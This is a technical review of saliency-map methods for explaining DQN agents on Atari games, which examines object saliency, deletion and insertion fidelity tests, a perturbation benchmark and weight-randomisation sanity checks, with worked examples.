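Their objection applies strongly to Sundar's comparison. Object saliency gives the top rank to the object whose removal lowers the Q-value most, and the deletion test starts by hiding that object. Apart from the softmax and the random pixels, this nearly repeats the measurement that produced the ranking. The optimised mask was the only rival that kept up in the early steps, and it is also the only one of the four that comes from deleting parts of the frame.

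I would not call this cheating if relevance means the effect of removing something, because a method that measures this effect directly should do better than one that estimates it from gradients. The later steps are also a harder test for object saliency, because several objects are missing by then and the method only removed them one at a time. It would rank both of the interchangeable power pellets from the earlier example near the bottom, since removing either one alone has little effect.

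The comparison would be fairer if it included other methods that hide parts of the frame. Sundar discusses the blur-based method of Greydanus and colleagues but did not test it, and also left out occlusion, RISE and LIME. We therefore can't tell whether object saliency did best because whole objects are a better unit than patches or simply because it deletes parts of the frame.

The replacement for the hidden pixels also matters. A square of random pixels doesn't resemble anything in MsPacman, so the agent may react to the square itself as well as to the loss of what it covers. Huber and colleagues used black in one version of their test because it resembles the background of most Atari games. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* later defined a deletion test for agents that fills the pixels with a reference value chosen for each environment. Its score is the area under the curve, so lower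 is better. Nobody seems to have repeated Sundar's test with a different replacement.

### How much one episode can show

All of Sundar's AOPC results come from one game, one trained DQN and one episode. Successive frames of an episode are very similar, so a thousand of them contain much less information than a thousand unrelated photographs. The thesis describes the curves without giving AOPC values, and it has no error bars or other measure of variation between frames or random seeds. The gap between guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, which Sundar calls marginal, could easily be due to chance. Object saliency's lead may be large enough to appear again if the experiment were repeated, but this can't be checked from the published description.

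The order might also differ for another agent. Samek and colleagues measured AOPC while training a classifier and found that it tended to rise with the classifier's accuracy. They conclude that a map's quality depends on the network as well as the method. Sundar made object maps for two other agents, but compared them by eye and reported no AOPC.

Sundar concludes from the comparison that object saliency identifies more relevant pixels and is more robust. AOPC tests only relevance, not robustness, because it doesn't compare the maps of two slightly different inputs.

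### The argument from adversarial noise

Sundar also argued for treating objects as the unit because adversarial noise ended up only on objects as the limit on the noise became tighter. But this pattern may come partly from how the limit works.

The limit ε restricts the size of the noise, which the thesis lists three ways to measure. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The norm used is not given in the figures with the noise.

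Suppose an image has three pixels, and the slopes of the loss that the attacker wants to increase are 4, 2 and 1. For small ε, the most effective noise under each norm is:

| Norm | Change to the pixel with slope 4 | Change to the pixel with slope 2 | Change to the pixel with slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | ε | ε | ε |
| L2 | 0.87ε | 0.44ε | 0.22ε |
| L1 | ε | 0 | 0 |

Under L∞, halving ε halves every change, but the noise stays on all three pixels. The formula in the thesis works this way, so Sundar's result is puzzling. Under L2, the noise also fades by the same proportion everywhere. If the software rounds brightness to whole numbers, however, the smallest changes would disappear first, and only the pixels with steep slopes would still have noise.

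L1 produces the pattern most directly, because it puts all the noise on the pixel with the steepest slope until that pixel reaches its maximum brightness or darkness, before changing the next one. Reducing ε therefore reduces the number of altered pixels for any network, including one that ignores objects. The informative part of Sundar's result would then be the location of the last altered pixels, which shows that the steepest slopes were on objects.

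This fits poorly with the AOPC result. If steep slopes were a good guide to what matters, the plain gradient map should have done well, but its score was below zero for part of the test. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the noise uses the slopes of a loss while the map uses those of a Q-value, and because a gradient map could rank the right pixels first and the rest poorly. But anyone who accepts the noise argument still has to explain the gradient map's low score.

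Other agents' gradients also spread well beyond objects. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested 50 agents on each version of a custom Pong game and found that gradient maps put more than 60% of their relevance on the background. However, the background has so many pixels that the largest gradients could still have been on objects.

A more direct experiment would add equally strong noise to object pixels and to the same number of background pixels, and count how often each changes the agent's action. Sundar doesn't report this experiment. Even a clear result would only show that object pixels matter. A method that hides small patches could find those pixels too.

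### A student's test on Breakout

*Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Helmboldt, 2022) reports a larger deletion test on Breakout, where the player moves a platform to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. It is a master's thesis, and the available copy still has a placeholder for the day of submission, so it deserves less weight than a reviewed paper. The test leaves out object saliency, but it covers eight other methods and two agents, and one of those methods uses the same segmentation algorithm as Sundar's object finder.

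In Helmboldt's test, the agent plays using altered frames. At every step, a method makes a saliency map of the real frames, the program paints a fixed percentage of the highest-ranked pixels black, and the agent chooses its move from what is left. Helmboldt blacked out up to 10% of the pixels and recorded the percentage needed to reduce the agent's score to 5% of its normal level.

Both agents were double DQNs, a variant of the DQN, with the same network design. During training, only one received a signal that losing a life ends the game. That agent averaged a score of 380, compared with 38 for the other.

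| Method | Deletion needed, weaker agent | Deletion needed, stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Plain gradient | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| LIME, Quickshift segments | Not reached | 1.4% |
| Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM multiplied by the gradient) | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Grad-CAM | Not reached | 2.7% |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb segments | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | Not reached | Not reached |

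LIME with Felzenszwalb segments is the closest to Sundar's version of object saliency, and with the stronger agent it needed three times as much deletion as the plain gradient. One might expect the opposite from Sundar's result, but this doesn't refute it, because LIME hides segments in combinations, the game is different and the test measures the score instead of a single output. The ball may also be part of the problem, because it covers only a few pixels and a segmentation algorithm can easily merge it with the background. No map of the segments can then rank the ball separately. LRP, the most successful method, removed the ball and a few pixels of the platform.

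The results for Grad-CAM count somewhat against Sundar's explanation. Both of Helmboldt's agents learned to predict rewards, but Grad-CAM failed with one and did moderately well with the other. Helmboldt suspects that Grad-CAM's maps are too coarse, but this explanation is also untested.

More surprisingly, the stronger agent also played almost as badly as a random agent when the deletions were guided by RISE and LIME, which mostly removed bricks and left the ball and platform visible. Helmboldt infers that the agent uses the bricks as points of reference. Alternatively, the agent may play badly because a black hole appears in a part of the wall where it has never seen one. Deleting the same number of random pixels would help to separate these explanations, but Helmboldt compared the scores only with those of the random agent.

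The exact percentages are not reliable either. Helmboldt ran only one episode at each deletion level, and the scores fluctuated. When parts of the screen were blacked out according to Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, the weaker agent sometimes reached twice its normal score. Helmboldt ranked each method by the first deletion level at which the score fell to the threshold, so one unlucky episode could decide a method's rank. Guided Grad-CAM got its 1.6% this way, even though most of its scores at higher deletion levels were back above the threshold.

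### No known replication

There appears to be no later deletion test that includes object-level saliency. Puri and colleagues applied the object formula to 100 chess puzzles and compared its scores with the pieces that three expert players had marked as important. Atrey and colleagues included object saliency when they altered the game state in Breakout and Amidar to check what readers had inferred from the maps. Neither experiment tests whether removing the objects ranked highest by a map changes the agent's output most.

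## Does a map explain the choice of action or the value of the situation?

Sundar's deletion test measured how strongly the agent preferred its action, but the test's object maps came from the raw Q-value. A Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is, and a region of the screen may affect one without the other.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2022) scores five kinds of map separately on how well they explain the choice of action and the value of the situation. Object saliency was not one of them, but the results for the most similar kinds suggest which of the two an object map mostly reflects.

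### Two parts of one Q-value

Suppose an agent can go left, down or up, with Q-values of 12, 10 and 8. It goes left. The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the mean Q-value over all actions:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (1/n) Σ_b Q(s, b)

where n is the number of actions. The mean here is 10, so left has an advantage of 2. The table gives the values after covering the score display, and after covering a ghost instead.

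| Frame | Left | Down | Up | Mean | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Score display covered | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Ghost covered | 10 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 0 |

Without the score display, the agent expects 5 points less whatever it does, but it still goes left. Without the ghost, it goes down.

A Q-value is the mean plus the advantage, so any fall in it is the sum of the changes in those two parts. The fall of 5 for the score display comes entirely from the mean, and the fall of 2 for the ghost comes entirely from the advantage. The object score is the total fall, so an object map ranks the display above the ghost, although only the ghost changes the move.

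The blur-based score of Greydanus and colleagues, applied to all three Q-values, ranks the display even further above the ghost. The display gets ½(25 + 25 + 25) = 37.5 and the ghost gets ½(4 + 4 + 0) = 4. SARFA reverses this order, giving the display zero and the ghost about 0.8, because the softmax probability of left is 0.87 with or without the display but falls to 0.12 without the ghost.

Real agents seem to use the score display. Huber and colleagues point out that the score is a good indicator of a state's value, though under the rules of MsPacman a player doesn't need to know it to choose a move. None of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the score, while maps from the other methods did.

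The true state value for this agent is the highest Q-value, but subtracting it would give the best action an advantage of zero in every state. Huber and colleagues therefore subtract the mean instead, as Wang and colleagues did in their 2016 work on dueling networks, which estimate state value and advantage separately.

The chosen action's Q-value, which is used to test how well a map captures the state value, is not a pure measure of it either. In the example, covering the ghost lowers the Q-value of left by 2, but the highest Q-value is still 12 because the agent could go down instead.

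Actions that the agent never takes can also distort the mean. *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024), a dissertation that includes the benchmark, describes three agents trained on MsPacman for a user study. Two of them were clearly biased against certain actions, so their Q-values for those actions were learned from little experience and could be arbitrarily low.

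Suppose up is such an action, and covering a pellet changes the three values to 12, 10 and −10. The mean falls to 4 and the advantage of left rises from 2 to 8, although the gap between left and down is unchanged. The softmax share of left rises only from 0.87 to 0.88. Adding the same amount to every action's value changes neither measure, but the softmax share is less sensitive to the value of an action the agent was already unlikely to choose.

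### Restoring a hidden frame

Huber and colleagues measure fidelity with an insertion curve. For each state, the test runs as follows:

1. Make a saliency map for the action the agent chose.
2. Hide the whole input, either with black or with random brightness values.
3. Restore the 84 pixels that the map ranks highest, run the network and record its output for the chosen action.
4. Restore the next 84 pixels and record again, until the frame is complete.

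An 84 by 84 frame has 7,056 pixels, so each step restores about 1.2% of the frame and the whole curve takes 84 steps. LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score, so the test restores superpixels in order of score and the pixels within each one in random order.

The result for a state is the area under the curve. Suppose restoring the hidden frame takes three steps and raises the output from 2 to 10. A map that produces outputs of 2, 8, 9 and 10 has an average height of 7.25, while one that produces 2, 3, 5 and 10 has an average of 5. The first average is higher because the influential pixels were restored earlier.

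The test measures either the Q-value or the advantage and uses either the black or the random fill, so each map gets four results. Huber and colleagues used two fills because earlier work on image classifiers had found that the fill strongly affects such tests.

Each of the four games had its own DQN, which produced the 1,000 states for that game. DQNs play Breakout and Space Invaders very well, but MsPacman and Frostbite badly. Maps of random numbers served as a baseline.

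### Putting the states on one scale

Since the MsPacman agent's Q-values differ so much between states, a plain average would depend mostly on the high ones. Huber and colleagues tried two ways of rescaling the curves. One divides every output x by the output t for the complete frame, so that each curve ends at 1. The other also subtracts the output b for the hidden frame:

f(x) = (x − b)/(t − b)

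This makes each curve start at 0 and end at 1. Huber and colleagues calculated the areas for 28 versions of occlusion on 1,000 MsPacman states with both fills, and preferred the scaling with the lowest standard deviation. The table gives the range of standard deviations they report over the 28 versions.

| Output measured | No rescaling | x/t | (x − b)/(t − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 5.16 to 10.17 | 1.14 to 2.06 | 10.33 to 48.56 |
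| Advantage | 0.84 to 1.42 | 1.99 to 3.78 | 9.45 to 165.20 |

They therefore divided the Q-values by t and left the advantages as they were.

The full rescaling fails because the agents sometimes give a hidden frame a higher Q-value than the real one. If b is 12 and t is 10, a partly restored frame with an output of 14 gets (14 − 12)/(10 − 12) = −1, so a rise in the Q-value counts as a fall. The result can also become extremely large, in either direction, when b and t are nearly equal.

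The standard deviation is a doubtful measure of the test's reliability here because it depends on the units. Counting rewards in tens of points would make it ten times smaller without making the test any more reliable. Dividing Q-values that can reach 50 by t shrinks them in a similar way, so part of the improvement from 5.16 to 1.14 may be due only to the change of scale.

Dividing by t also creates the opposite imbalance, because states with low Q-values may now dominate the average. If a partly restored frame raises the Q-value to 5 above t, the rescaled output is 6 when t is 1 but only 1.1 when t is 50.

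### Tuning 4,918 settings on ten states

Every method in the benchmark has settings, such as the size and colour of a patch or the number of random masks, which Huber and colleagues chose by computer. For each setting, they averaged the areas for the two fills, standardised the Q-value and advantage results so that they counted equally, and added the two results together.

Running 4,918 settings on 1,000 states would have taken far too long, so the researchers looked for ten states that could represent the rest. They compared 22 sets of ten, ten of them random and 12 from variants of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that selects important states that differ from one another. With the best set, the ranking of the 28 versions of occlusion was almost the same as with the full 1,000 MsPacman states. The Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was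 0.96 for the advantage and 0.95 for the state value.

This is good evidence that the ten states work for occlusion on MsPacman, but weaker evidence that they work for RISE and LIME, which were not used to choose them. The states also appear to come only from MsPacman, so the settings may work less well for the other three games.

The search tried 4,848 settings for RISE and LIME combined, but only 40 for occlusion (ten patch sizes, two colours, with and without a softmax), 20 for SARFA and ten for the blur-based score. It therefore had many more chances to find a RISE or LIME setting that happened to suit ten particular states.

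A time limit lowered the scores of occlusion and SARFA. Huber and colleagues accepted only settings that took up to three seconds per map on their machine, which had an Nvidia GTX Titan X graphics card. Occlusion had a combined score of 6.76 with black patches of a single pixel, but each map took 10.9 seconds. The final version used patches of 2 by 2 pixels, which scored 2.33 and took 2.8 seconds. SARFA scored 7.03 with black spots that had a radius of one pixel, but took about 12 seconds, and the version within the limit scored 1.46. The benchmark therefore compares the best maps each method can make in three seconds.

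RISE with 3,000 masks always took about five seconds. LIME's time depended on the segmentation algorithm. With the slowest settings for each, it took 3.9 seconds with SLIC, 12.5 with Quickshift and 33.6 with Felzenszwalb, the algorithm in Sundar's object finder.

A one-pixel patch requires 7,056 runs of the network, so these times imply about 1.6 milliseconds per run. At that rate, the 151 runs that object saliency needs for a maze with 150 objects would take roughly a quarter of a second on the same machine, not counting the time to find the objects.

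### Results with black fill

The table gives the average area over 1,000 states when the test hides the frame with black. The LIME column gives the best result from the three segmentation algorithms in each row, which slightly overstates LIME's performance.

| Game and output | Occlusion | Blur-based score | SARFA | RISE | Best LIME | Random maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
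| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
| MsPacman, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
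| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

Huber and colleagues conclude that occlusion is best for the state value and SARFA for the advantage. The claim about SARFA has stronger support, since SARFA leads in three of the four games. With black fill, occlusion leads on the Q-value only in MsPacman and Frostbite. All three versions of LIME beat occlusion very narrowly in Space Invaders and by a wide margin in Breakout.

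The difference is clearest in MsPacman, where SARFA has the highest area for the advantage but is not far above random maps for the Q-value. A map that explains why the agent goes left can therefore be a poor explanation of why it assigns a high value to its situation.

Many of the Q-value areas are greater than 1, even though the curves end at 1. If the area is the average height of the curve, as seems likely from the size of the numbers, the agent's Q-value was often higher for a partly hidden frame than for the complete one. For occlusion in Frostbite, it would be 5.65 times as high on average, although a few states with very low Q-values could account for much of this.

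Signed maps may produce this effect. Occlusion ranks the regions that raise the Q-value first and those that lower it last. The test therefore restores the supportive parts of the screen early and keeps the threats hidden almost until the end, so for most of the curve the Q-value is higher than it would be with the full screen visible. If a map ranked regions by the size of their effect, the test would restore a dangerous enemy early and the area under the curve would be smaller, even if the ranking by size were perfect.

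The blur-based score has no sign, which could be one reason for its low Q-value areas. But occlusion with grey patches keeps the sign and did no better in Frostbite, where its area was 0.50 and the blur-based score's was 0.58. The mismatch between the map's fill and the test's fill explains the low areas at least as well.

Breakout is an exception to most of the pattern. The SLIC version of LIME came first or second in all four tests there. The Felzenszwalb version had the highest Q-value area, 7.48, with a standard deviation of 9.6, but in Helmboldt's deletion test on Breakout it needed more deletion than most other methods to ruin the stronger agent's play. The two tests used different agents and measures, and a region can affect the Q-value in a single frame without being necessary for hitting the ball. Breakout also has the largest standard deviations of the four games.

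### The fill of the map and the fill of the test

Occlusion and SARFA both used a black fill in their final settings, and both did badly when the test hid the frame with random values. Huber and colleagues therefore reran them, changing only the fill to grey patches for occlusion and blurred spots for SARFA. The table compares the two versions on MsPacman and Frostbite, each on the output it suits best.

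| Map | Output measured | MsPacman, black test | MsPacman, random test | Frostbite, black test | Frostbite, random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.54 | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| Occlusion, grey | Q-value | 0.32 | 2.98 | 0.50 | 3.54 |
| Random maps | Q-value | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| SARFA, black | Advantage | 1.70 | −0.74 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| SARFA, blurred | Advantage | 0.23 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
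| Random maps | Advantage | 0.06 | −0.22 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The colour of the occlusion patch matters more here than the choice of method. Black occlusion gives the best map for the Q-value in the black test but a worse one than random numbers in the random test, and the reverse is true of grey occlusion.

Grey probably matches the random fill because random brightness values average to a medium grey, so a network layer that adds up neighbouring pixels would compute a similar total for both. The match between blur and random fill is harder to explain. Huber and colleagues found it surprising because blurring is meant to avoid depending on a particular colour.

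Relevance always refers to one kind of change, and blacking out a ghost is a different change from turning it grey, so a map's rank can depend on which change the experimenter chooses without the test having failed. Huber and colleagues take roughly this view. They conclude that no method finds the most relevant region in general, and advise researchers to decide first which kind of change they want to know about, and whether they want to explain the choice of action or the state value.

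RISE's results depended least on the fill. It beat the random maps in 14 of the 16 combinations of game, output and fill, while no other method in the main experiment beat them in more than 11. One possible reason is that RISE scores each pixel while about half the frame is hidden, which resembles the middle of the insertion test, whereas occlusion hides only one small patch. But RISE was rarely the best method. Its area for the advantage in MsPacman with black fill was 0.21, compared with 1.70 for SARFA.

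The advantage with random fill was the hardest test. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random maps had a higher average than every method in the main experiment. Their leads were tiny, 0.40 against 0.38 and 0.89 against 0.87, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 4.2, and could easily be chance. Still, none of the methods clearly beat the random maps in these two tests. After the change of fill, both grey occlusion and blurred SARFA had higher averages than the random maps.

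Some of the areas are negative, most often with random fill, because some agents give a fully hidden frame a strongly negative Q-value or advantage. A screen of random pixels is unlike any frame in the agent's training, so the agent's output for it may mean very little.

The 2024 dissertation by Huber repeats the benchmark's figures and conclusions without new runs.

### What follows for object-level saliency

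The benchmark did not test object saliency, so what follows is inferred from the methods it did test. The best substitute is occlusion with black patches. It subtracts the same two Q-values as object saliency, and in MsPacman, where Huber and colleagues describe the background as black, painting a patch black removes what is in it. But occlusion covers a square of 2 by 2 pixels instead of a whole object.

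SARFA's final version covered parts of the image with black spots similar in size to occlusion's, so the two methods differ almost only in their formula. Occlusion's area for the advantage was 72% of SARFA's in MsPacman, about half in Frostbite and Space Invaders, and almost zero in Breakout. An object map based on the raw Q-value should likewise explain the state value better than the choice of action.

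A raw score based on the Q-value would probably contain some information about the choice of action, because a Q-value includes the advantage. In MsPacman, occlusion's area for the advantage was 1.23, compared with 0.06 for random maps. The raw score goes wrong mainly for objects that make every action better or worse by a similar amount. The game's score display and the row of spare lives are likely examples, if the object finder detects them.

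The remedy costs almost nothing, because the runs that produce an object map already return every Q-value needed to calculate the change in advantage:

w_A = A(s, a) − A(sₒ, a)

In the opening example, this gives the score display 0 and the ghost 2. It is also close to Puri and colleagues' requirement for SARFA that a feature should score highly only if removing it lowers the chosen action's Q-value substantially more than the other actions' Q-values. A softmax share would also give the display 0.

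The evidence on whether a softmax improves such maps is mixed. Huber and colleagues tried occlusion with and without a softmax during tuning, and Huber's dissertation lists the best settings. The version without the softmax had the higher combined score in all four pairs listed.

| Patch | Without softmax | With softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Black, 1 pixel | 6.76 | 3.42 |
| Grey, 1 pixel | 3.44 | 3.03 |
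| Black, 2 by 2 pixels | 2.33 | 0.93 |
| Grey, 2 by 2 pixels | 0.26 | 0.04 |

However, the combined score adds the results for the Q-value and the advantage. A softmax could have improved the maps as explanations of the choice and still lowered the combined score, because it largely discards the state value. The list doesn't include the separate results, which would show whether this happened.

Puri and colleagues used their 100 chess puzzles to test SARFA's two ingredients separately, the fall in the softmax share and the change among the other actions. The full formula was better than either ingredient alone at picking out the pieces that experts had marked. This suggests that a softmax by itself may not be enough, but the test compared the maps with human judgement and did not measure the effect on the agent.

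Object saliency came first in Sundar's deletion test despite the mismatch between its score and the softmax share. Perhaps few objects in that episode shifted all the Q-values together, or the mismatch lowered the other four methods' results just as much.

The raw Q-value is still the right quantity for some purposes. Sundar presents object saliency partly as a way to show how agents' value functions differ, and a saliency score used for this should include the state value. If one agent has learned to use the game's score display and another has not, their object maps should differ at the display even when both agents go left.

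## Does the map depend on what the agent has learned?

Unlike deletion and insertion tests, which change only the screen, the weight randomisation test changes the agent's network. It replaces the learned weights with random numbers and checks whether the saliency map for the same screen changes too. If a map of MsPacman looks the same for a trained agent as for a network that has learned nothing, it can't explain what the agent has learned.

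Most of the perturbation methods tested this way on Atari agents have passed. The blur-based score of Greydanus and colleagues barely depended on the network's last layer. LIME scored poorly on one measure, though that measure was probably unfair to it. Nobody seems to have tested object saliency, and the usual measures would suit it even less than they suit LIME.

### Randomising one layer after another

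Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the test for image classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Make a saliency map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and make the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer back as well, make another map, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

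A standard DQN has three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, so each state yields five new maps.

Adebayo and colleagues used three measures of similarity. Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. It is 1 for the same order, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for a reversed order. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the average, the spread and the joint variation of the scores in small windows. The third measure builds histograms of the edge directions in small cells of each map and calculates the correlation between the two maps' histograms.

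Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps for classifiers changed when the weights changed. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when every layer was randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

In maps that multiply the gradient by the image, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, because the outline came from the image. However, the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation fell to zero almost immediately.

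### What a failure means

A faithful saliency map must change when the effects it describes change. Suppose blacking out a cherry lowers the trained agent's Q-value for moving left by 6, and blacking out a ghost lowers it by 2. After the output layer is randomized, removing the cherry might raise that Q-value by 1 and removing the ghost might lower it by 3. If a method still gives each object the same score as before, its scores must depend on something other than the Q-values, perhaps the image.

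But a faithful map need not change completely when the output weights are randomized. If the early layers ignore the row of spare lives, no output weights can make the lives matter, so their score should be zero before and after. Strong signals also tend to survive, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. By their formula, if one group of inputs to a unit is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group has about a 3% chance of contributing more once the weights are random.

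The image also affects how similar the maps from a trained and a random network look. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that when an image contains only a single digit, a random network may also respond mainly to the digit, so the two maps can rightly look alike. They combined pairs of photographs into single images and trained a network to name only the photograph from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for a random one, so it passed the sanity check on this task. Their evidence is a set of example maps, but the objection is reasonable, though probably weaker for MsPacman, where the screen is full of objects.

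### Why a pass proves little

A method that ignored the agent and returned new random numbers each time would easily pass the test, because its maps would have almost nothing in common. Binder and colleagues prove that uncorrelated noise gets nearly the best possible SSIM result, and argue that this favours gradient maps, which are often noisy.

A method could also use the agent's outputs but rank the parts of the input in exactly the reverse order of importance. Reversing all the maps leaves the similarity between them unchanged, so this method would pass whenever the correct one did.

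The weight randomisation test can also disagree with deletion tests. On three classifiers, Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient under randomisation but clearly better when they blurred the highest-ranked regions. They recommend using weight randomisation only to check whether the weights affect a map, not to rank methods.

### The test on Atari agents

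Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, ran the test on DQNs that play MsPacman. They used a variant of LRP that follows only the strongest input through most of the convolutional layers, which produces sparse maps. The maps depended on the learned weights, but not enough on those of the two fully connected layers, which turn the detected patterns into Q-values. SSIM stayed fairly high throughout, which they attribute to the many zeros that all the maps had in the same places.

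Two years later, *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* extended the test to occlusion, the blur-based score, SARFA, RISE and LIME. Huber, Limmer and André, who wrote the paper, believed they were the first to test different perturbation methods this way on any kind of model. They used 1,000 states from each of four games and the same DQNs as in their insertion test.

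The three measures were first checked on 100 pairs of random maps, and the average similarities were all between 0.009 and 0.037. The test only works if unrelated maps get low values like these, but this also means that a saliency method that produced pure noise would do well on it.

Random weights can reverse a map's signs without changing its pattern, so that every region that supported an action now counts against it. Huber, Limmer and André therefore also calculated each similarity with the new map multiplied by −1, and kept the higher value. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf had used a similar precaution in *When Explanations Lie* (2020), which found that several propagation methods fail the test.

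Occlusion, SARFA and RISE passed. Huber, Limmer and André say these methods depended on the weights about as much as the best gradient and propagation methods did in earlier tests on classifiers. The article plots the similarities as curves, without a table of values. The 99% confidence bands are so narrow that they are barely visible in the combined results, but they don't show whether other agents trained on the same games would give the same results.

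### Repairing the blur-based score

The blur-based score depended little on the output layer, which most directly influences the agent's decision. This was surprising because the method is very similar to occlusion. The two differ mainly in how they alter a region and how they calculate the score, so Huber, Limmer and André changed one of these at a time.

The map's weak dependence on the weights came from the formula rather than the blur. Painting the spots black instead of blurring them made little difference, but replacing the formula with the one from occlusion, which uses only the Q-value of the chosen action, made the map depend much more on the weights.

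They suggest that the original formula measures a general disturbance of the outputs because it takes all the actions into account. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the output layer receives two numbers from the layer before it. Blurring a ghost lowers the first by 3 and the second by 4, while blurring a pellet lowers only the first, by 1. The trained layer calculates the value of left with weights 0.8 and −0.6, and the value of down with 0.6 and 0.8. The random weights are 0.5 and 1 for left, and −1 and 0.5 for down.

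| Output layer | Region blurred | Fall in Q-value of left | Fall in Q-value of down | Blur-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Ghost | 0 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Trained | Pellet | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Random | Ghost | 5.5 | −1 | 15.6 |
| Random | Pellet | 0.5 | −1 | 0.6 |

For the trained agent, only the pellet affects the value of going left. For an agent with random weights, the ghost affects that value far more than the pellet does, so a map based only on the value of going left reverses the ranking of the two objects. The blur-based score ranks the ghost far above the pellet for both agents.

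The reason is that blurring the ghost disturbs the input to the output layer more. Let d be the list of changes in that input. If the n actions have independent random weights with mean 0 and variance σ², the average blur-based score is

½nσ²‖d‖²

where ‖d‖² is the sum of the squared changes. On average, the score then depends only on how large the disturbance is. The earlier layers determine this, so randomising the output layer doesn't change it. If the score for the trained agent also roughly follows the size of the disturbance, the two maps will look alike.

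But the repair changed two things. The original formula squares the changes for all the actions, whereas the occlusion formula uses the signed change for one action. Huber, Limmer and André attribute the improvement to counting only one action, and call their result the first computational evidence for Puri and colleagues' objection to scores that count every action. But keeping the sign may also have helped. For some of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested, the rank correlation stayed high when they ignored the signs and vanished when they kept them. Testing ½[Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)]², which counts only the chosen action but still squares the change, could separate the two explanations.

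The benchmark doesn't report an insertion test of the repaired score, so it is unclear whether the repair also makes the map better at ranking regions.

### LIME and the borders of its superpixels

LIME did well on rank correlation and SSIM, but its edge histograms remained very similar after randomisation. Huber, Limmer and André think the superpixels are the likely cause. Superpixel borders depend only on the frame, so they stay the same when the weights change. Suppose two neighbouring superpixels score 5 and 1 with the trained network, and 2 and 3 with a random one. Both maps have an edge along the same border, even though the order of the scores has reversed.

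This explanation is convincing, but the paper doesn't test it. A simple check would be to assign random scores to LIME's superpixels and measure how similar the resulting maps' edge histograms are. If they were as similar as those of LIME's actual maps, the superpixel borders alone would account for the result. The random maps used to calibrate the benchmark couldn't reveal this problem because each pixel had its own random value, so the maps had no borders in common.

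*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that coarse maps stay structurally more similar after randomisation, which affects Grad-CAM. The choice of similarity measure matters for other maps too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) compared maps from an image classifier before and after randomisation, and found them more similar by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation.

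### A fair test for object saliency

Sundar's thesis doesn't report a weight randomisation test, and no later test of object saliency for agents appears to exist. The closest is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), which tests explanations of networks that locate objects in photographs. How object saliency would do can therefore only be inferred from how the methods in the Atari benchmark did.

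Like a LIME map, an object map has fixed outlines, because template matching and segmentation use only the image. Its edge histograms would therefore stay similar whatever the network had learned. The background is also fixed, because pixels outside the objects have no score and normally appear as zeros. These shared zeros could keep SSIM high, as in the sparse LRP maps.

Even rank correlation can be badly wrong if it compares pixels. Suppose a frame has 80 background pixels and four objects of five pixels each. The table gives invented scores for a trained network and two random ones.

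| | Trained network | Random network A | Random network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Cherry | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Pellet | 4 | 7 | −1 |
| Spare life | 2 | 3 | −3 |
| Rank correlation with the trained network, over pixels | | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Rank correlation with the trained network, over objects | | 0 | 1 |

Network A ranks the objects in an order unrelated to the original, but the correlation over pixels is nearly perfect because the background is below every object in both maps. Network B keeps the original order, but its correlation over pixels is low, only because two scores have become negative, which moves the background from the bottom of the ranking to the middle.

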